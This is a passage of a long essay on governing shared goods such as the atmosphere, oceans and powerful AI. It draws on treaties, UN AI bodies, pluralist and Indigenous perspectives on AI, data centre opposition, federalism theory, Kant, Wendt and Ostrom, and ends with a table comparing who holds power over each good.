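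The only binding AI treaty that governments have agreed on is much milder. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, but they may exempt national security. The convention sets no limit on how powerful a model may become.

### The countries without a seat

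In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General reported which countries had taken part in seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the Council of Europe. Seven countries, all rich, had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members. It scheduled the dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body may deal with military AI or make binding decisions. The panel is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy.

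So the 118 countries now have a place to speak, but no power over the companies in the table. The American government has told the Security Council that it rejects centralised international control of AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. It would give poorer countries another place to speak and give China more influence over what they discuss.

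Some proposals instead take this dependence as their starting point. Brookings (2026) considers full AI sovereignty out of reach for almost every country and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on, spreads its purchases among suppliers and insists on standards that let it switch between them. *Programmable Sovereignty* goes further, suggesting that countries outside the United States and China pool enough computing power to keep going if a supplier cut them off. The pool is meant to make their rules credible, because a supplier can ignore a country's rules if that country has nowhere else to turn. Such a pool would have been useful in June 2026, but it would be expensive, would probably run on Nvidia's chips, and would need its members to agree on who may use it in a crisis.

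### A quilt instead of a single ethics

All these schemes concern who may build powerful AI. In a 2025 paper whose title compares progress to sewing a "patchy, and polychrome quilt", Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask instead whose values an AI system should follow. They object to the usual search for one set of values that suits everyone.

Leibo and colleagues trace the search for a single ethics to an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would agree on one. They consider this assumption doubtful and unnecessary. Communities have long lived together without such agreement, using customs, bargains and sanctions to keep their quarrels from becoming destructive. The researchers propose that designers treat disagreement as normal and follow four principles. An AI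 system should act on the norms of the setting it is in, communities should be able to adapt it, its behaviour should keep changing as norms change, and many overlapping authorities should govern it.

This is close to Nozick's argument that people differ too much for one kind of life to suit everyone, and it adds that AI systems can differ too. An assistant in a monastery could decline to joke about God, while one in a comedy club could joke about him freely. This approach also addresses the danger that a few companies whose models advise a billion people could make the world's moral views more alike without intending to.

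The proposal works for a system's effects on the people who chose it, but it is much weaker when one community's system affects another. A community could adapt its assistant to help with blackmail or to write malware for a holy war, and protecting its neighbours would require a rule that the community had not agreed to. Leibo and colleagues can reply that overlapping authorities would supply such rules, as they do for people. But someone must be able to enforce those rules, and for closed models that is usually the company, which decides how far each community's system may differ. With open weights, the company can no longer veto a community's changes or protect others from them.

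### AI from other worlds

Decolonial writers think the harms of AI begin before anyone chooses a model's values. In the 2020 paper *Decolonial AI*, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued that the industry can repeat colonial patterns. Poorly paid workers in poorer countries label its data, and companies test systems where legal protection is weak, as Cambridge Analytica did in elections in Nigeria and Kenya before it became notorious elsewhere. *Decolonial AI* recommends "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of the industry learn from those at its edges.

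Anderson (2025), a historian of ancient Greece who writes on the pluriverse, argues in *AI in This World and the Next* that current AI is built to perpetuate the modern capitalist world and treats as real only what that world recognises. He borrows an example from the sociologists John Law and Annemarie Mol, about the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Cumbria. For vets, a sheep was a possibly infected body; for epidemiologists, a probability; for officials, a price; and for farmers, an animal with a name. A model that decided which sheep to kill would have had to use one of these versions, and the farmers' would have been the hardest to put into data.

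Anderson thinks modified AI could help people live within the planet's limits, but only if they also change how they live. He bases this partly on the "consistent sustainability" of non-modern communities, a phrase that overstates their record. Māori settlers hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a century or two of reaching New Zealand. His point about what a model leaves out does not depend on that history.

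Some Indigenous designers would rather remake the technology than refuse it. In the 2018 essay *Making Kin with the Machines*, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether people might owe AI the kind of respect they owe other non-human relations. Kite, who is Lakota, starts with the stones and metals in the hardware and the places where they were mined. A position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI, which followed from 2019 workshops in Honolulu, asks designers to apply their ethics to everything a system depends on, including mines and energy, and to begin with the needs of a particular community.

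Te Hiku's Māori speech recognition is the best evidence that such projects can work, but Te Hiku trained its models on Nvidia's chips. A community can control its data and decide what its models are for while still relying on the same few suppliers as everyone else. That may be acceptable for a speech model, which needs little computing, but it would not give a community any influence over the most powerful systems.

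### Refusing the building

Data centres have to be built somewhere, which gives local people leverage. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of data centre projects that residents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most residents objected to noise, electricity bills or water use rather than to AI.

Refusal often moves or changes a project without ending it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large data centre, which would have used the city's water in a desert. The developer carried on in the surrounding county with a design that needs less water. In Santiago, Chile, Google said in 2024 that it would restart its application for a data centre, this time with air cooling, after residents had fought its water use for years and an environmental court had partly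 reversed its permit. These changes helped the neighbours but did not slow AI, because general refusal is a weakest-link good and a developer needs only one willing town.

Borders also help developers separate a project's benefits from its harms. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its owner put gas turbines to power it just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators approve the turbines, while residents of both states breathe the exhaust. Similarly, Brazilian counties tolerated more sewage in rivers close to where the rivers flowed out of the county.

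The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, one of the Haudenosaunee peoples, has opposed a data centre beside its territory in western New York. The site adjoins woods where members of the Nation hunt and gather medicines. Air cooling or a cheaper electricity tariff would not settle an objection like this. The Nation also does not govern the land where the data centre would stand.

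## Who sets the rules

The Tonawanda Seneca can explain what they would lose if a data centre were built beside their woods, but other people decide whether that loss counts as a harm and whether anyone must avoid causing it. Power over a shared good consists of the powers to define the harm, limit the total harm people may cause, vote on or veto the rule, pay for it, check compliance, and act against violators. One body can hold all of these powers, as UniGov does, or different groups can hold them.

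### How one treaty divides the work

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, divides authority more carefully than most treaties. Panels of scientists report on the state of the ozone layer, but governments decide which chemicals to control. Governments can speed up an agreed phase-out by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones, so neither group can impose a faster timetable on the other. The decision binds even the governments that voted against it. But when a new chemical is added to the treaty, each government has to ratify the change for itself. The fund that helps poorer countries comply has an executive committee with seven members from each group.

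Governments report their own production of CFC-11, a banned chemical, but independent scientists also measure it in the air. In 2018 those scientists announced that emissions had been rising for several years, although governments reported producing almost none. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The governments' own reports would not have revealed the illegal production.

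The voting rule determines how badly a minority can do. In the example of twenty communities under one sky, a majority of eleven could demand so much protection from the other nine that the nine would be worse off than with no authority. A veto for every community would prevent that. But if the eleven write the proposal and the nine can only accept or refuse it, the eleven can still keep nearly all the gain. They can demand 25.8 units, which leaves each of the nine gaining about 20 a year, barely more than the 19.5 it would gain alone, while each of the eleven gains about 293.

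### Too weak or too strong

A common authority also has to obey its own rules, although nobody stands above it to make it do so. In a federation, according to *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast 2005), the centre needs enough power to provide shared goods and punish members that shirk, but it can use the same power to take over the members' own affairs. A federal constitution therefore lasts only if the centre and the members each do better by keeping to it. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast 2007) notes that reducing the danger of shirking increases the danger of a takeover, and vice versa.

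The United States began with a central government that was too weak. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states often paid late or only in part. Congress proposed a 5 per cent duty on imports, which needed the consent of every state. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and a second attempt failed four years later because of the conditions New York attached. Russia's central government has been both too weak and too strong. In the 1990s many regions withheld taxes and passed laws that contradicted the federal constitution. Vladimir Putin then strengthened the central government, and from 2005 he replaced elected governors with his own nominees.

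The example of the twenty communities shows why the two dangers are hard to separate. A community that secretly drops from 20 units to one gains 180.5 a year. If inspectors catch half the cheats, the fine must exceed 361 to deter cheating. That is twice what a community gains from cooperation in a year, so an authority that can impose it could also ruin an honest member with a false accusation. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of cheats, a fine of just over 190 is enough. Good measurement therefore reduces both dangers, if inspectors can measure chimneys without watching people's homes.

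The threat that members will leave does not restrain an authority over the atmosphere the way it restrains an ordinary government, because a community gains by leaving and free-riding on the others even if the authority has treated it well. Making it harder to leave stops the free-riding, but it also traps members whom the authority abuses.

De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that members can together restrain the centre by cooperating until it breaks the rules and then punishing it. Suppose the centre's officials receive a surplus of 100 a year from the members' dues. If they discount the future at 5 per cent a year, keeping their jobs is worth about 2,000 to them. If they could seize 361 from each of five communities before the rest dismissed them, they would take 1,805 and lose 2,000. With six communities they would take 2,166, which is more than their jobs are worth. The members therefore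 have to react early, and each has to trust that the others will react too. A constitution helps by setting limits that everybody can recognise, so members do not have to work out from scratch what counts as abuse.

In this example, the members also need to be able to replace the officials without ending the cooperation, since few would carry out a threat to go back to acting alone. The majority must also not profit from the abuse. If officials rob nine communities and share the proceeds with the other eleven, a clear constitution will let the eleven see that something is wrong, but they will have no selfish reason to stop it. Protection for the nine then depends on courts, vetoes or the majority's conscience.

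### Kant's alliance

Immanuel Kant had a similar idea of a constitution in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that even a race of devils could live under good laws, as long as they could think, because a well-designed state sets selfish aims against one another. He compared states without a common law to lawless individuals, each judging its own case. In theory, he thought, they should give up this freedom and form a growing state that would eventually include every nation. Since they refuse, he settled for an alliance against war, which he admitted could always break down.

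Kant also feared that one power might absorb all the others. He thought that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a single power would become "a soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate, competing states, even though this risked war.

Scholars disagree about this passage. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Fang reports that Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant rejected only a world state created by force, while Arthur Ripstein thinks the target was colonialism. Fang replies that Kant believed most states had begun in violence and could still reform themselves. On Fang's reading, reform is possible when the public discusses how it is governed, but the affairs of a world state would be too remote from people's lives to keep them interested. Its rulers would have no rivals, which would give them less reason to allow the freedom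 that trade and education depend on. Bryan Caplan has a similar worry about a world government without foreign examples.

Kant's definition of despotism is more useful for designing institutions than his remark about size. He held that a government is despotic when those who make the laws also carry them out. By that test, a small body can be more dangerous than its size suggests. The International Seabed Authority writes the rules for mining, grants the contracts, inspects the miners and would collect part of the proceeds, although separate organs within it do some of this work. The ozone treaty does better on this test because the scientists who detect cheating do not set the limits or spend the money.

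### Wendt's world state

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that Kant stopped too early. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world state would therefore only have to make binding decisions about force. It would not need a single army, because national forces could act on its behalf, much as NATO members do now, and it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. Wendt suggests that a completed version of the European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

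Wendt argues that states that cannot trust each other keep developing better weapons, which makes war more destructive and security harder to achieve alone. Fear alone does not make states merge, though, because nuclear powers can deter each other while staying separate. He adds that people and groups also want recognition, meaning that others treat them as independent and owed certain rights, and that they fight until they get it. An alliance for mutual defence would bring them close, but each state would keep the right to withdraw and attack. He argues that recognition is secure only when some common power can enforce it.

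On this theory a despotic world state could not last, because the people it treated as inferiors would keep struggling. Wendt also applies the charge of despotism to sovereign states, which can already kill foreigners without answering to them. His examples in 2003 were the civilians American forces had killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) based the case for a world state on the democratic principle that power should be accountable to everyone it affects. He says a people cannot draw its own border democratically, because the outsiders had no vote on where it went. He answers the objection that a world democracy would be too large by pointing to India, a democracy with over a billion people and hundreds of languages.

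Wendt's reassurance about despotism applies only in the long run. He concedes that unequal political orders have survived for long periods, and he expects a world state to be able to prevent secession, so several generations could live under a despotic one before it fell. The historical evidence is also ambiguous. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC and fewer than 200 states now. The number of states has risen since 1945, but he counts that in his favour too, because colonised peoples had to win recognition before they could join anything freely. His theory is hard to test because it can explain both mergers and break-ups.

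Wendt's world state would stop islands from attacking each other but not from burning coal, since he limits its authority to organised violence. Yet his democratic principle covers pollution as well as violence. A Marshall Islander is affected by American energy policy at least as much as a Canadian is by most American decisions. If the principle extends that far, it is hard to see where it ends, because almost everything a large country does affects somebody abroad. Alexander's Loose Principle of Harm has the same weakness.

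### Rules that users make for themselves

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying shared resources that people managed without a ruler or private owners. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who had quarrelled over the best places to set their nets. Around 1970 they began to list the fishing sites and draw lots for them each September. Each boat moved one site east every day through January and one site west every day after that, so everyone had a turn at the good spots. The system needed little policing, because a fisher whose day had come to use a good site would notice an intruder there.

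Ostrom compared such successes with failures and found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
- Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to the users.
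- Penalties start small and grow if somebody keeps offending.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
- Where the resource is part of a larger one, people organise in several layers.

The simple model of the twenty communities leaves out most of this, including conversation. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom (2009) reports in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, people who shared a resource overused it much less when they could talk to each other, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also gave her reason to doubt that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

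Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that had tested the eight principles and found them well supported. This is good evidence that the principles describe how successful local commons work, but weaker evidence that a failing community could recover by adopting them, because trust among neighbours may produce both good rules and a healthy forest.

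The atmosphere lacks several of these features. Nobody can exclude a user from it, most of its users will never meet, and no small penalty will deter a large country. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that larger numbers of users and greater cultural differences make rules harder to agree on. International treaties also usually need the consent of every country they bind, which gives reluctant governments a strong bargaining position. Local commons can learn from each other's mistakes, but people have only one globe to experiment with, which also limits Nozick's filter.

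She still thought it wrong to wait for a global treaty on climate change. In 2009 and 2010, she argued for a polycentric approach, in which households, cities, regions and countries all act, because many measures also benefit the people who take them. Insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and fewer cars mean cleaner air in a city. She acknowledged that this approach allows free-riding and that a factory can escape one region's rules by moving to another.

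In the earlier model, suppose each unit of protection is worth 1 to every community and local benefits add another 3 for the community that supplies it. Each community acting alone then supplies 4 units instead of 1, but this is only about a sixth of the 23 units each that would be best for the group. The local benefit would have to reach 18 for separate action to supply half of the best amount. Polycentric action is therefore worth having with or without a treaty, but it can replace one only where the local benefits are very large, as they may be where solar power has become cheaper than coal.

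### Planetary bodies for planetary problems

Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman argue in *Children of a Modest Star* (2024) that decisions should be made by the smallest unit able to handle them, a principle called subsidiarity. They conclude that for the climate or a pandemic, that unit is the whole planet. Planetary bodies would protect the conditions for human and other life. National governments would handle economic development and redistribution, and local governments would adapt policies to local conditions and preferences.

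They propose separate institutions with narrow tasks, such as one each for the climate, pandemics and biodiversity, rather than a world state. Unlike the present UN system, these institutions would not answer to national governments. Experts would be central to decisions and would answer to "new forms of democratic publics". Scientists and others able to imagine the lives of animals would speak for other species, a little like the representatives in Latour's parliament of things.

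Blake and Gilman are right about the fault in the present system. The World Health Organization cannot overrule its member governments, which have reasons to hide outbreaks or hold back vaccines. Narrow bodies would also be harder to turn into a general tyranny than a single government would. But their tasks would overlap. A climate body might want dams, biofuel plantations and mines for battery metals in places that a biodiversity body wants to protect. Such conflicts would either go unresolved or need a higher authority to settle them, which would bring back the world state. Seabed miners and marine reserves already fall under separate bodies with no common superior.

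Whoever decides which matters are planetary and which are local gains power. Blake and Gilman's list of planetary challenges includes climate change and space junk, but also soil health and the depletion of fresh water. A body responsible for the world's soils would have a reason to tell almost every village how to farm. Casper Bruun Jensen objects that whoever draws nested scales has partly decided which uses of a river matter. The objection is stronger here because the planetary decision would be binding.

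Like UniGov, a climate body could not decide by measurement alone how much harm is too much. The new publics would have to make that judgement, and the book's introduction says little about what form they would take. Mario Blaser, who wants solutions to grow out of particular places, would reject the direction of the whole scheme. Blake and Gilman acknowledge that they draw mainly on North Atlantic thought and mostly leave Indigenous traditions aside. They argue that Western science is precise enough to let people test claims about the planet. That is a fair reason to let scientists measure the harm, but a much weaker reason to let a single tradition design the institutions.

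They expect some readers to find the plan "madly ambitious, if not unhinged and perilous", and admit they have sometimes thought so themselves. They do not expect governments to create such bodies soon. The harder question is how the bodies would make a powerful state obey. In the federalism model, members submit to a centre when it can penalise shirking and still leave them better off than they would be alone. A large country that can refuse inspection, ignore a fine and still enjoy everyone else's protection has no such reason to submit.

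### Urgency and consent

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte distrusts a common argument for strong planetary institutions, that there is no time for anything slower. In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2021) he argues that colonisers have repeatedly justified taking Indigenous land by describing some danger as both urgent and unprecedented. If a danger is urgent, there seems to be no time to seek consent, and if it is unprecedented, there seems to be nothing to learn from the past. Neither description fits the experience of many Indigenous peoples, who have already lived through the loss of their homelands and the collapse of the ecosystems they relied on.

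The Kinzua Dam in Pennsylvania is an example of the pattern. The US Army Corps of Engineers built it in the 1960s, mainly to protect Pittsburgh and other downstream places from floods. The reservoir covered about 10,000 acres of Seneca land that a 1794 treaty had guaranteed, and about 600 people had to move. The Seneca Nation had hired its own engineer, who proposed diverting the water elsewhere.

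Climate policy can repeat the pattern. On the Fosen peninsula in Norway, energy companies built wind farms on the winter pastures of Sámi reindeer herders. In October 2021 the Norwegian Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the licences violated the herders' right to practise their culture. It accepted that the country needed renewable energy, but found that the companies could have built elsewhere. The turbines kept running after the ruling, and the herders settled with the operators in 2023 and 2024.

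In *Too Late for Indigenous Climate Justice* (2020), Whyte writes that societies need consent, trust and reciprocity to cooperate without injustice, and that colonialism destroyed these relations long ago. Rebuilding them takes a long time, perhaps longer than is left to avoid dangerous warming. He accepts that the climate is changing quickly, but concludes that hurried climate action without these relations is likely to harm Indigenous peoples again.

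The strongest reply is that delay also harms people who have little power. The Marshall Islanders never consented to the emissions that are raising the sea around them, and the sea rises further with each year of negotiation. Many of the people most exposed to heat, floods and failed harvests are poor or Indigenous themselves.

The two arguments conflict less when we look at what each party is refusing. The Fosen herders refused to let others build on their pasture. An oil exporter that rejects a climate rule wants to keep changing other people's weather. A system could protect both the herders and the islanders in many cases by requiring the herders' consent and denying the exporter a veto. It would not settle every case, such as a village that refuses vaccination. Builders also cannot always find another site. In 2022 John Owen and colleagues estimated that 54 per cent of about 5,000 mining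 projects for the metals used in clean energy are on or near Indigenous peoples' land.

### Five shared goods compared

Present arrangements often do the reverse, since oil exporters have a veto at climate conferences and the herders' victory in court did not remove the turbines. The table sets out who held each power in the five cases in December 2026:

| | Who defines the harm | Who can block a rule | Who pays | Who enforces | What voice small communities have |
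|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atmosphere** | Scientists measure the warming. The International Court of Justice has called a failure to prevent it unlawful, but each government writes its own pledge. | A handful of governments, because climate conferences work by consensus | Each country for its own cuts, with some aid for poorer ones. People who suffer the damage bear most of its cost. | Nobody directly. The EU and Britain are introducing charges on some imports. | Island states can vote, block texts and go to court. Peoples without a state depend on governments or campaigns. |
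| **Oceans** | Coastal states within 200 miles. Beyond that, fisheries bodies, the Seabed Authority and the parties to the High Seas Treaty. | Any state can stay outside a treaty. A quarter of the parties can block a high-seas reserve. | Coastal states for patrols and fishing fleets for access. Everyone who depends on a stock pays for overfishing. | Coastal states in their own zones, and the country whose flag a ship flies on the high seas | Pacific tuna states set terms for foreign fleets. Indigenous peoples advise on reserves but do not vote. |
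| **Pathogens** | Governments report outbreaks, and the World Health Organization declares emergencies. | Governments that withhold agreement on sharing samples and vaccines, or reject new health regulations | National health budgets and donors. Manufacturers would give up part of their output under the unfinished agreement. | Governments, at their own borders and factories | Some communities can close their roads. Their government controls the samples and negotiates for the vaccines. |
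| **Information networks** | National governments, platform owners and the moderators of small servers | Companies can refuse a government's order unless it can reach their money or staff. | Companies for platforms and most cables. Volunteers, donors and some public funds support small networks. | Companies, courts and national regulators | A server can block its neighbours but has no say over the large platforms or the cables. |
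| **Powerful AI** | Mostly the developers, and the governments of the countries where they are based | The United States and China can each prevent an effective global rule. | Developers for testing and safeguards. Victims of misuse bear much of the damage. | The American government through orders and export controls, and companies through their own terms. Nobody can recall published weights. | Towns can refuse a data centre. Most countries have a seat in a UN dialogue that makes no binding decisions. |
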